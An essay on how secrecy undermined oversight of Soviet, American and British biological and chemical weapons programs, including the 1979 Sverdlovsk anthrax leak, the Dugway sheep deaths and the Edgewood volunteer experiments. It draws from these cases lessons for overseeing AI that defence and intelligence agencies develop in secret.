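# What oversight failures in state biological and chemical programs suggest for governing government AI development

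## Secret state research and the people who check it

Since the First World War, governments have run secret research on biological and chemical agents, both to build weapons and to defend against them. Surviving records from several of these programs describe accidents, disobeyed orders, laboratories that shipped live pathogens they believed were dead, and inspectors who left without finding what they had come for. Defence and intelligence agencies now build and adapt artificial intelligence (AI) under similar secrecy, so these cases are relevant to who can check a program that most people are not allowed to know about, and what good the checking does. Oversight here means the checking of a program by people who do not run it and who have some power to demand information or correction.

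### Why governments do the work themselves

A government that expects an enemy to use a nerve agent wants masks, drugs and detectors that work against it, and somebody has to handle the agent to test them. Few private firms have a reason to do that, and few governments would want them to. Governments also pursue such research because they fear rivals, sometimes on the basis of false information. In the late 1960s US officials ran a deception campaign implying that their country had a clandestine biological weapons program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think the campaign may have helped the Soviet program along by strengthening a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped theirs. Their history of the Soviet program is the subject of FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

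Outsiders have trouble telling defence from offence. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz calls biological agents "multi-use". According to Lawfare's summary of his book *Living Weapons*, he argues that a defensive program can easily become an offensive one and that many of the materials have essential civilian uses. Writing for Rorotoko, Koblentz named weaker civilian oversight as one of the results. Political leaders also have a conflict of interest because, as Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, they order weapons programs and make the laws and regulations that govern them.

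### Who may know

The American secrecy rules are a useful example because they are public. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order by President Obama, set three levels of classification by the harm a leak could do: confidential for damage to national security, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read a file, a person needs not only a clearance at the right level but also a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know" the contents.

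Compartmentation goes further by limiting knowledge of a program to named people, so that even cleared colleagues and superiors may not know of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes a compartment as a separate control within a classification level, not a fourth level above top secret. The intelligence agencies call their compartments controlled access programs, and the Pentagon calls its own special access programs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) distinguishes three grades of special access program. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" program is secret, though officials must still report it to Congress. "Waived" programs are the most sensitive, and most members of the responsible committees never learn of them.

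Suppose the Pentagon opens an unacknowledged program at one of its laboratories to test protective equipment against a new toxin. Only people on the access list are told about it. A microbiologist down the corridor with a top secret clearance is not told unless she is on the list, and neither is her head of department. The laboratory's safety officer has no automatic right to know either. A reporter who files a freedom of information request can get a reply that neither confirms nor denies that any records exist.

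Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a special access program may not start until 30 days after the defence committees in Congress receive notice of it. The Secretary of Defense may leave information out of reports to those committees if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, a group that the Federation of American Scientists puts at eight people. Within the executive branch, the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system and has a right of access to special access programs. An agency head can restrict that access to the office's director and one employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

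The 2009 order also contains safeguards. Officials may not classify information to conceal law-breaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. People who hold classified information may challenge its status without retribution and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The weakness is that only people who already have access to the information can bring a challenge.

Compartments protect against spies, but they also cut off criticism. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay that draws on historians of nuclear strategy, recounts how President Truman and other senior US decision-makers outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the country's growing nuclear stockpile. Later, RAND Corporation analysts found problems with the Air Force's plans for striking Soviet forces, but Strategic Air Command could dismiss their findings because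 it had not shared its intelligence with them. After expensive failures in special access programs, such as the Navy's A-12 aircraft, the House Armed Services Committee concluded in 1991 that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support." FAS judged in 2013 that the Pentagon had since made its management of these programs more standard, but said nobody could tell whether the programs were more successful.

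### The kinds of overseer

An internal safety office is closest to the work. Its staff know the site and can act the same day, but they answer to the leaders whose program they check, and those leaders may also want other things from them. Pentagon officials told auditors that their Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up AI adoption through rigorous assessment and monitoring. An inspector general's office is further from the work. It audits and investigates the US government department it belongs to, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. Inspectors general audited the A-12 program only after it had gone wrong.

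A legislative auditor works for parliament or Congress. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which compares records and practice with a stated standard. It then reports findings and recommendations, but cannot make a department act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Pentagon, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out recommendations GAO had already made.

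Legislative committees can do that because they write the laws and approve funding, including what the Congressional Research Service categorizes as classified funding for research and development. But they may lack the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains, for instance, that the executive sometimes notifies only small groups of members about covert action.

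An outside regulator belongs to a different agency from the one it regulates. It may license work, send inspectors to see whether a site follows the rules, and in the strongest cases use stop authority, the legal power to halt work until the operator corrects a fault. Courts and inquests come in after the harm. They can compel witnesses to testify and often do so in public, but somebody must first bring a claim, a charge or a body. (An inquest is a formal inquiry into a death.)

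Treaty inspectors are the only overseers on this list who answer to other states. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate, and nobody routinely checks the declarations its members exchange.

The remaining checks are whistleblowers and the press. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing, and the law protects some ways of doing so. Under the U.S. Code, certain secrecy agreements may not bar the people who sign them from making disclosures to Congress, or from telling an authorised official what is essential to reporting a violation of law. Journalists have no right of entry, so they depend on leaks, documents and people willing to talk.

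*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols", in which legislators routinely look for problems, from "fire alarms", in which they set up ways for citizens and interest groups to complain and then respond to the complaints. The paper defends fire alarms as a sensible use of legislators' time. *Congressional Oversight* (Brookings, 2016) gives a less flattering reason for their popularity, which is that routine monitoring wins few votes while scandals make headlines. Fire alarms may be enough for ordinary policy, since farmers or patients notice when a program hurts them. A secret program has far fewer people in a position to notice anything, and those who do may not know whom to blame.

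### What counts as government AI development

Government AI development covers any AI system built, trained, adapted or tested by or for a defence or intelligence agency. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told US agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI to their needs. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customise one or develop their own.

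Much of this work starts from a company's model. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of contractors that enable agencies to use off-the-shelf language models on confidential data without altering the models, a market that one founder put at about $2 billion. Sometimes the developer makes a special version. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information." In March 2026 The Decoder, citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, wrote that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions on classified data. Until then, models could process such data but not be trained on it.

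If an agency or its contractor changes how a model behaves, overseers can no longer rely on a safety test of the public version to show how the secret version will act. Anyone running a new test would need a clearance, and perhaps a place on an access list too.

All this has moved quickly from planning to use. In May 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and reported that 1.3 million of its personnel had used its own AI platform within five months. (Anthropic was not among the eight; DW attributes that to a dispute over safety restrictions on military use.)

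It is reasonable to doubt that past biological and chemical programs offer lessons for governing state AI development. The more familiar comparison between AI and nuclear weapons raises the same doubt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on that comparison. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, digital and hard to detect, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device. Hatz replies that many authors don't need the two to be alike, because they are borrowing concepts or looking for warnings, and can learn even from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. This defence applies to biological and chemical programs best where the evidence concerns institutions, because restricting access to a secret program keeps inspectors out in much the same way whether the program works on pathogens or AI models.

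### Five questions for every case

An anthrax leak in a Soviet city and a shipping error at a US Army site appear to have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about both.

1. **Who knew?** In a compartmented program the answer can leave out people who were formally in charge.
2. **Who had the right to look?** A right on paper may be worth little to an official who lacks the clearance, or who has never heard of the program.
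3. **What brought the fault to light?** It may have been a routine check, a complaint, a defector or a death.
4. **Who could force a correction?** An auditor can recommend one. A regulator with stop authority can close the laboratory.
5. **Did the correction last?** New rules cost little to announce, and the evidence on whether people kept them often comes years later, from the next failure.

### The failures nobody found

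Historians can study only the failures that surfaced, and this distorts any count. Two laboratories might each have twenty serious faults in a decade. Regulators inspect one and find ten, while nobody inspects the other and only one of its faults becomes public. The inspected laboratory then looks ten times as dangerous in the public record, although the two are equally bad.

Secrecy also limits which programs historians can examine. Declassified papers mostly concern programs that governments have closed. Under the White House's 2009 order, officials can keep most information secret for up to 25 years from its origin, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction for longer. Some sites have never opened, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas concede that they do not know what has gone on inside three biological facilities of the Russian defence ministry.

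Secrecy also biases comparisons between overseers. When a safety officer catches a mistake and the laboratory fixes it quietly, the paperwork stays in a classified file, while courts and newspapers publish what they find. A simple count of who exposed the known failures would therefore understate the contribution of safety officers relative to that of judges and reporters.

So the cases show how particular faults were discovered, who had missed them and how long they had stayed hidden, but they cannot give a failure rate for secret laboratories. The recorded delays also probably understate how long faults stay hidden, because the faults that have been hidden longest are not yet in the record.

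## The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The disease mainly affects livestock, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in the spores of the bacterium that causes it. The spores came from a secret military laboratory in the city, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A Russian president admitted the true source thirteen years later.

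### A program without outside checks

The laboratory was part of a biological weapons program that began in 1928. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion, and a few months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, a new organisation that passed as civilian.

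The Defence Ministry's main institutes were at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes the Sverdlovsk institute as mainly a factory for the pathogens used in weapons. Biopreparat dated from a secret 1971 edict, and Zilinskas lists five major facilities it ran in the 1980s, from Leningrad to Kazakhstan.

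Leitenberg names three groups that kept the program going: a small circle of senior scientists at the Academy of Sciences, the General Staff's 15th Directorate, and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission. All three wanted the weapons, and none was independent of the people making them. Zilinskas quotes the Soviet analyst Vitaly Tsygichko as saying that under Leonid Brezhnev there was "essentially no political oversight over the force-building process". Mikhail Gorbachev later knew that the program existed and denied it to Western leaders, but according to Leitenberg, military officials habitually lied to him too.

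The secrecy also applied between Soviet ministries. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that a Soviet diplomat once asked him for the coordinates of the Sverdlovsk laboratory, because the Foreign Ministry needed them for a treaty declaration and the Defence Ministry would not hand them over.

The program had an earlier warning about working near a city. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of a military institute outside Moscow, caught plague in an experiment without knowing it and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. Kremlin officials moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres away, but by 1949 the Defence Ministry was staffing its new plant inside Sverdlovsk.

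### What the doctors were not told

The leak happened on Monday 2 April 1979 at Compound 19, a closed military site where about 5,000 people lived. The first victims fell ill two days later, and doctors at Hospital No. 20 took the illness for pneumonia. Zenova (1990) interviewed some of the doctors eleven years later for *Military Secret*, an article in the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*. N. Bezrukov, who ran the resuscitation unit, said that five or six patients had died in the same way before he and his colleagues suspected a dangerous infection. The staff then stayed at the hospital to avoid infecting their families. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so they could have gone home if Compound 19 had told them what had leaked.

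B. Zislin, the region's chief anaesthesiologist, called the health department and asked that the military say whether it had caused the outbreak. Half an hour later someone called back and told him that everything was fine with the military. Another doctor, a member of the emergency commission, told Zenova that colleagues had compared a map of the area with wind directions and seen that the patients all came from the same place. When they asked visiting officials questions, the officials advised them, politely and very firmly, to keep quiet.

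Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the case list in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Zenova found that local newspapers first warned about sick livestock on 13 April, four days after the first deaths at Hospital No. 20. Inspectors burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and police shot stray dogs. Fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which is not a usual precaution against food poisoning.

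NWA Online's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* quotes Viktor Romanenko, then a public health researcher in the city, on the meat story: "We all understood that this was utter nonsense." He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the medical records from his office and confiscated hospital files.

The death toll remains in dispute. Soviet doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. A later government list, compiled from KGB records to compensate families, names 68 dead. Meselson and colleagues accepted 65 of those as anthrax cases and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66. They think the list may be nearly complete because it closely matched gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* calls the true number unknown because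 the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

### Rumours and satellite pictures

Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and its journalists did not investigate. Zenova, who worked at a local paper in 1979, remembers the whole staff staring in horror at the telephone after an American correspondent got through. The first report came from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, the newspaper ran a brief item in October 1979 saying that a germ accident had killed thousands, and published details early in 1980.

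US analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. In October 1979 the CIA had thought the evidence was too weak to blame a biological weapon. By March 1980 the Pentagon's intelligence agency believed the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents.

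The analysts were right about the source but wrong about much else. They thought that the later victims had eaten contaminated beef, and a CIA memorandum claimed that the Soviets had used almost only soldiers to deal with the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues later found that the military took little or no part in the medical response. The Reagan administration also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Wade (1994) recounts in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* that the samples turned out to be the droppings of jungle bees. Meselson did much of the work to discredit the accusation. He already doubted the anthrax claim, and Wampler and Blanton think that the failure of the yellow rain accusation probably strengthened his doubts, since both claims came from the same intelligence agencies.

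### The briefing in Moscow

The CIA asked Meselson in 1980 to help assess the evidence. He concluded that someone had to go to Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials repeatedly refused his requests to visit. In August 1986 they invited him to Moscow instead. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records what four doctors who had worked on the outbreak told him there.

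The Soviet doctors blamed the outbreak on a 29-ton batch of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. They said workers at the plant had kept no record of sterilisation times and had moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. By their account, animals caught anthrax from the feed, their owners sold the meat privately, and people who ate it developed intestinal anthrax. The doctors said that bacteria from the feed, the meat and the victims were the same strain. They showed autopsy photographs and handed over original warning posters. They also admitted that the factory and the veterinary services had been negligent, which probably made the account easier to believe.

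The most senior of the four, Pyotr Burgasov, was hardly an independent witness. He was a deputy health minister who had directed the response in 1979, and Zilinskas identifies him as a general who had earlier been a deputy head of the Soviet program for defence against biological weapons.

A cable from U.S. Embassy Moscow, *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (1986), records that Meselson told American diplomats the Soviet account, which blamed contaminated meat, was a plausible scenario. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, went to Moscow that October. In a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), he judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and the émigrés' testimony mostly hearsay. He advised Washington to keep asking about secret military work but to stop treating the epidemic as important evidence of it.

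Meselson now says that readers mistook his notes on the briefing for his own opinion, and that he had always considered a visit essential. His account is only partly convincing because, although he did keep asking to go, Wampler and Blanton report that he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

There was also a respectable scientific reason to doubt a leak. People had fallen ill over about six weeks, while textbooks gave an incubation period of about a week or less. Contaminated meat stored in refrigerators could keep infecting people long after a cloud of spores would have passed. Few people remembered older animal experiments in which spores had survived in the lungs for many weeks.

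Both men were experts, and both checked whether the Soviet account was consistent. It was, because the people giving it had also chosen the evidence. The visitors could not pick their own witnesses, walk into a hospital archive or speak to a family. Meselson said decades later that you can take a crazy story and "make it plausible by the way you design it". Even Donald Ellis, an American physicist who worked in Sverdlovsk for several weeks that spring, noticed nothing unusual. If an intelligence agency invited outside experts to review a secret AI system but chose which test results and staff they saw, it could get a sincere but worthless endorsement in the same way.

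### How the 1994 study found the source

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was finally able to investigate in the city, in June 1992 and again in August 1993, with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had tissue from 42 victims. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that all 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, but only nine had bleeding in those of the gut. This was strong evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, but it could not show where the spores had come from.

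To locate the source, the team needed to know where the victims had been. A member of parliament gave them the compensation list, which took the victims' names from KGB records. Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, asking where each person had worked and spent the days before falling ill.

The team knew where 66 victims, including some survivors, lived and worked. They marked where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April, placing workers at their workplaces and pensioners and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Of the other six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them through it.

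The team dated the leak from the movements of five men who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes for army reservists at Compound 32, next to Compound 19. A diary helped to establish that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April, so the team looked for a wind between those dates that blew along the strip.

An American archive held the wind directions that Sverdlovsk's airport had reported every three hours. In the period in question, the wind blew along the strip where the cases clustered only on 2 April, from before dawn until the evening. Fewer than 2% of the reports from the rest of the month showed wind from that direction.

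Sheep and cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages, all along an extension of the strip reaching up to 50 kilometres into the countryside. In Abramovo, at the far end, the first confirmed deaths came on 5 April. Years earlier, Meselson had read the names of some of these villages in a Soviet veterinary journal and noticed that four lay in a straight line, but he thought a highway might explain it. He could not tell without a date and the victims' whereabouts.

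Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores escaped from the military laboratory during the day on Monday, 2 April. The cases lay along the path of that day's wind. Tainted meat would have caused cases wherever it was sold and eaten, and there is no good reason for those places to line up with the wind on a single day. Meselson's team did not learn what the laboratory had been doing or how the spores got out.

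### Claims that rest on insiders

Much of the rest of the story comes from people who left the program. In Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, gives the usual explanation that workers forgot to replace an exhaust filter and noticed soon afterwards. Alibek is not the only source for this explanation, since a retired Soviet counterintelligence officer told a similar story in a 1992 documentary, citing telephone intercepts. Meselson says he does not know whether the explanation is true.

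Other claims have weaker support. According to The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec*, Alibek says he was told the often repeated figure of about 105 deaths. The estimate that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city is also his. FAS repeats a claim from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from Biopreparat in 1989, that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated.

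The evidence is less clear on whether Compound 19 was making anthrax for weapons in 1979. Alibek says it was, and Zilinskas, who interviewed many former program scientists, agrees. US analysts concluded the same because they estimated that the release was large. Meselson and colleagues estimated a far smaller release, which could have come from research that the convention allows. But the evidence that an illegal program existed does not depend on defectors, since Leitenberg cites Politburo papers and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program.

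### An admission and its retraction

Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President Bush privately that an accident at a weapons installation had caused the outbreak. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". He said the head of the KGB had told the defence minister to scrap the production facilities, but the military had moved them to another region. Zilinskas confirms that production moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

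Yeltsin's officials soon contradicted him. In September 1992 Anatoly Kuntsevich, the general in charge of Yeltsin's committee on biological and chemical disarmament, doubted that the laboratory was the source and promised a new investigation. No results had appeared when Meselson and colleagues published their study two years later. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, another general, told an interviewer that he had compared three explanations on a computer and that sabotage had scored highest. Since Vladimir Putin became president, Zilinskas writes, senior officials have insisted that the whole Soviet program was defensive. British and American teams entered some other Russian sites, but Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

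### Lives and trust

Some of the victims would probably have died even if the authorities had been open, but secrecy left less time to treat the others. In Meselson and colleagues' case list, at least 27 of the 66 dead fell ill on 12 April or later, ten days or more after the release. If Alibek is right that staff noticed the missing filter quickly, they could have warned the health department while most of these people were still well, and doctors could have started preventive antibiotics. Nobody knows how many people this would have saved.

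Because of the meat story, some of the help also went to the wrong people. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, although the Soviet doctors reported that no household had two cases. People who had been downwind with the patients were in more danger, for instance at a ceramics factory where at least 18 workers caught the disease. The vaccination campaign that began in mid-April did cover the right district.

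The loss of trust lasted longer. In 1990 nobody had given Bezrukov a true account, and he still believed that genetic engineers had created a germ to kill men of fighting age. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) later found no sign of engineering in the strain. Abroad, the lies made even an innocent explanation hard to accept. Wade asked why Moscow had answered with disinformation if this had been a mere research accident. The victims' families had less reason than anyone to trust official promises. Yeltsin signed a law in April 1992 to raise their pensions, but according to Wampler and Blanton, they had apparently still not received the money nine years later.

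## Nerve agent tests on open ground and on volunteers

Unlike Soviet citizens after the Sverdlovsk leak, Americans and Britons had a free press, independent courts and an elected opposition to turn to when their armed forces were testing nerve agents, which disrupt the nervous system and can stop a person breathing. Even so, the US Army denied for a week that it had carried out the test that preceded the deaths of thousands of sheep in Utah, and a British airman's family waited half a century for a public inquest into his death.

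### Dead sheep in Skull Valley

Dugway Proving Ground is an Army test range in the Utah desert. Deseret News' *Lethal Breeze* draws on Army documents that list 1,635 open-air trials of nerve agents between 1951 and 1969. In one trial, on 13 March 1968, a jet sprayed VX over a target area about 27 miles west of Skull Valley, where ranchers grazed sheep. *Army: Nerve Agent Near Dead Utah Sheep in '68* (Woolf, 1998) reports that a tank malfunctioned and kept releasing VX as the jet climbed away, and that the wind later shifted towards the herds. The next day, sheep were collapsing across the valley.

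Counts of the dead sheep vary. *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway* (Ison, 1995) gives 6,400. The ranchers claimed compensation for 6,249, including 1,877 that they shot because they could not sell the meat or wool.

According to Axios' *Flashback* (2024), Army personnel said they had run no recent hazardous tests and were "definitely not responsible". On 21 March Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document describing the VX test. Axios reports that the Pentagon had let the document out by mistake. Officials asked the senator's staff to withdraw it, but his press assistant replied that the copy carried no restriction and the news was already out. Meanwhile, officers at Dugway were assuring reporters and Alvin Hatch, who owned most of the sheep, that their test methods could not have hurt any animal. Ranchers later said the denials had deprived them of the chance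 to treat the herds.

Scientists at a federal disease laboratory in Atlanta then compared samples from the valley with VX the Army had supplied. They concluded that the reactions "can only be attributed to the same chemical," according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate*.

The Army paid $376,685, about twice the market value of the sheep. Nobody involved wanted a long investigation. Al Mauroni, who directed an Air Force center on unconventional weapons, wrote for the Modern War Institute (2018) that Army headquarters wanted to compensate the ranchers without admitting fault and get Dugway's scientists back to work.

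Mauroni also doubts that VX was the cause and suggests a farm chemical instead, but VX remains much more likely. His reasons are that Dugway's scientists could account for 98% of what the jet had sprayed, other animals seemed healthy, and sheep that the scientists dosed with VX did not show the same symptoms. However, people also found a few dead birds and rabbits, and Woolf describes a 1972 Army study in which sheep that ate grass contaminated with VX developed exactly the symptoms seen in Skull Valley, while sheep given common insecticides did not.

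The Army had more evidence than it published. In 1970 researchers at Edgewood Arsenal, its chemical laboratory in Maryland, reported that snow and grass from the area contained VX. They called the evidence of nerve agent "incontrovertible", but wrote only that it was "possible" the original quantity had been enough to kill the sheep. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) does not clearly distinguish these two findings. The Army sent the confidential report to a few military libraries and declassified it in 1978, but apparently did not distribute it further. Woolf made it public in the *Salt Lake Tribune* on 1 January 1998, thirty years after the deaths. Dugway's commander responded that the Army "did not, and still doesn't, accept responsibility".

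### What the 1969 law requires

Utah's politicians had reasons not to press the Army. The military was the state's largest employer, and the Army might have moved its base elsewhere. The pressure came instead from Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York who saw an NBC program about the sheep in February 1969. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Environmental Dangers of Open-Air Testing of Lethal Chemicals* (1969) records the evidence a subcommittee took on the tests over two days that May. According to a speech in the Congressional Record, members of Congress had been only "vaguely aware" of chemical and biological weapons research until the sheep died.

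In November 1969 Congress passed section 409 of Public Law 91-121. Popular accounts often call it a ban, but it is a condition on spending. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody may spend federal money on open-air tests of lethal chemical agents or any biological warfare agent in the United States until the Secretary of Defense has taken these steps:

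1. Determine that the test is necessary in the interests of national security.
2. Give the details to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who may direct the Surgeon General and other qualified people to review the danger to public health and recommend precautions.
3. Carry out any precautions they recommend.
4. Notify the presiding officers of the Senate and the House at least 30 days before the test.

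Similar rules apply to moving such agents to or from a military base, and require ten days' notice to Congress and advance notice to the governors of states along the route. In 1970, Congress extended the rules to disposal, with 30 days' notice required.

Because the second step says "may", the health secretary can decide not to order a review. If the Surgeon General's recommendation would prevent a test, the President can decide that national security requires the test anyway. The 30-day notice then no longer applies, though the President must report the decision and the reasons to Congress as far ahead as practicable. The President can also suspend the rules during a war or national emergency. Mauroni points out that successive presidents have extended an emergency over the spread of chemical and biological weapons since 1990. Neither Congress nor a governor can veto a test under this procedure.

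These duties remain in force. The 1969 law also required an annual report to Congress on spending on chemical and biological agent research, which might have revealed a program earlier, but Congress repealed that requirement in 1996.

Open-air tests with real nerve agents stopped all the same. Dugway continued testing with simulants, less dangerous substitutes, and Mauroni complains that the Pentagon can no longer check its computer models of how agents spread against field data. Because he wants to loosen the restriction, his complaint is good evidence that it had an effect. The law was not the only cause, since President Nixon also moved against open-air testing in 1969 and Dugway lost 60% of its research budget. The law probably did more to prevent tests from resuming than to end them. A defense secretary who wanted to resume would have to justify a test and tell Congress a month ahead,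 and even Mauroni thinks resuming large tests at Dugway would be politically self-defeating.

A duty to give notice works only when officials know they are doing something that requires it. It did not help when Dugway later shipped live anthrax for years, because staff there believed the anthrax was dead.

### Consent at Edgewood Arsenal

Edgewood's doctors also tested chemicals on soldiers. According to the Military Health System's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015), they ran classified studies from 1955 to 1975 with nerve agents, antidotes, hallucinogenic drugs, irritants and blistering agents to learn how to protect American troops. The Army's general counsel told Congress that the Army had also wanted hallucinogens as an alternative to more drastic weapons and for intelligence work (Ablard, 1975, *Statement Before the Investigations Subcommittee House Armed Services*).

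Strict rules existed before the studies began. In his 1953 memorandum *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research*, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson adopted most of the Nuremberg Code, the principles for experiments on people that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. Researchers had to tell each volunteer the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment and its possible effects on health. The volunteer had to sign a consent form before a witness, and the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment in writing. But the memorandum was classified until August 1975, so soldiers at Edgewood could not look up the rules the Army had to follow.

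The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarises what the Army inspector general's investigators later found about departures from these rules. The Army's guidelines of June 1953 did not define which experiments needed the secretary's approval. That August, officials submitted seven projects for approval but not Operation TOP HAT, an exercise in Alabama in which Chemical Corps personnel tested ways to decontaminate people after exposure to mustard gas, nerve agents and biological agents. Officials treated the exercise as ordinary duty, and the men had neither volunteered nor been told what was happening.

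Approvals also became broader. Officials asked permission to test a class of drugs without naming the drug or the dose. In 1957 they tested stronger nerve agents without new approval, on the grounds that the work extended projects the Army had approved years earlier. By 1959 Army Secretary Wilber Brucker had given blanket approval to projects using "non-lethal incapacitating agents." An intelligence agency could weaken a rule for AI in the same way, by approving a type of system once and treating each more capable model as an extension.

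Consent procedures were also poor. GAO's *Review of the U.S. Army's Use of Volunteers in Research Experiments* (1984) cites the inspector general's finding that many volunteers signed an all-purpose agreement without details of the experiment or the chemical. The most obvious abuse came in tests of LSD as an aid to interrogation. Planners intended to tell the subjects, who were military intelligence personnel, that they would take part in tests of a "specific material", but not what it was or why the Army wanted it. Experimenters then slipped LSD into some of their cocktails at simulated parties. Ablard said the planners had withheld information so that suggestion would not distort the results. That may have been good experimental design, but it meant the subjects could not consent to taking the drug.

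### Why the inspector general came so late

The Army had an inspector general throughout, but he worked for the Army's leadership, and they did not order an investigation of drug testing until 21 July 1975. By then a presidential commission had disclosed that an Army civilian employee, later identified as Frank Olson, had killed himself days after receiving LSD. Congress and the press were asking questions. (The law behind today's departmental inspectors general, who report to Congress as well, dates from 1978.)

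Within three weeks the Army learned of another death, that of Harold Blauer, a patient at a New York psychiatric hospital who died after doctors working under an Army contract gave him a mescaline derivative. Ablard told Congress that important witnesses were dead or missing, that many early contracts had probably been routinely destroyed, and that the Army's list of about 600 people given LSD might be incomplete.

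In a March 1976 report, the inspector general blamed secrecy above all. Officials had kept the projects, the wider program and the consent guidelines secret, which made it easy to misunderstand or disregard the rules. Investigators also found that the medical records of Edgewood's volunteers did not mention the experiments or the chemicals, so a doctor who later treated one of these men could not have learned from his records what he had been exposed to.

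Acting Army Secretary Norman Augustine had stopped the experiments before the report by suspending all human testing on the day he ordered the investigation. Some reform had begun earlier, in 1974, when the Army set up an office to apply consistent ethical standards to research on people. The Department of the Army's *Use of Volunteers as Subjects of Research* (1974) gave the Army Surgeon General final approval over most research on volunteers, but made an exception for nuclear and chemical warfare agents, which left out the kind of research that had gone wrong at Edgewood.

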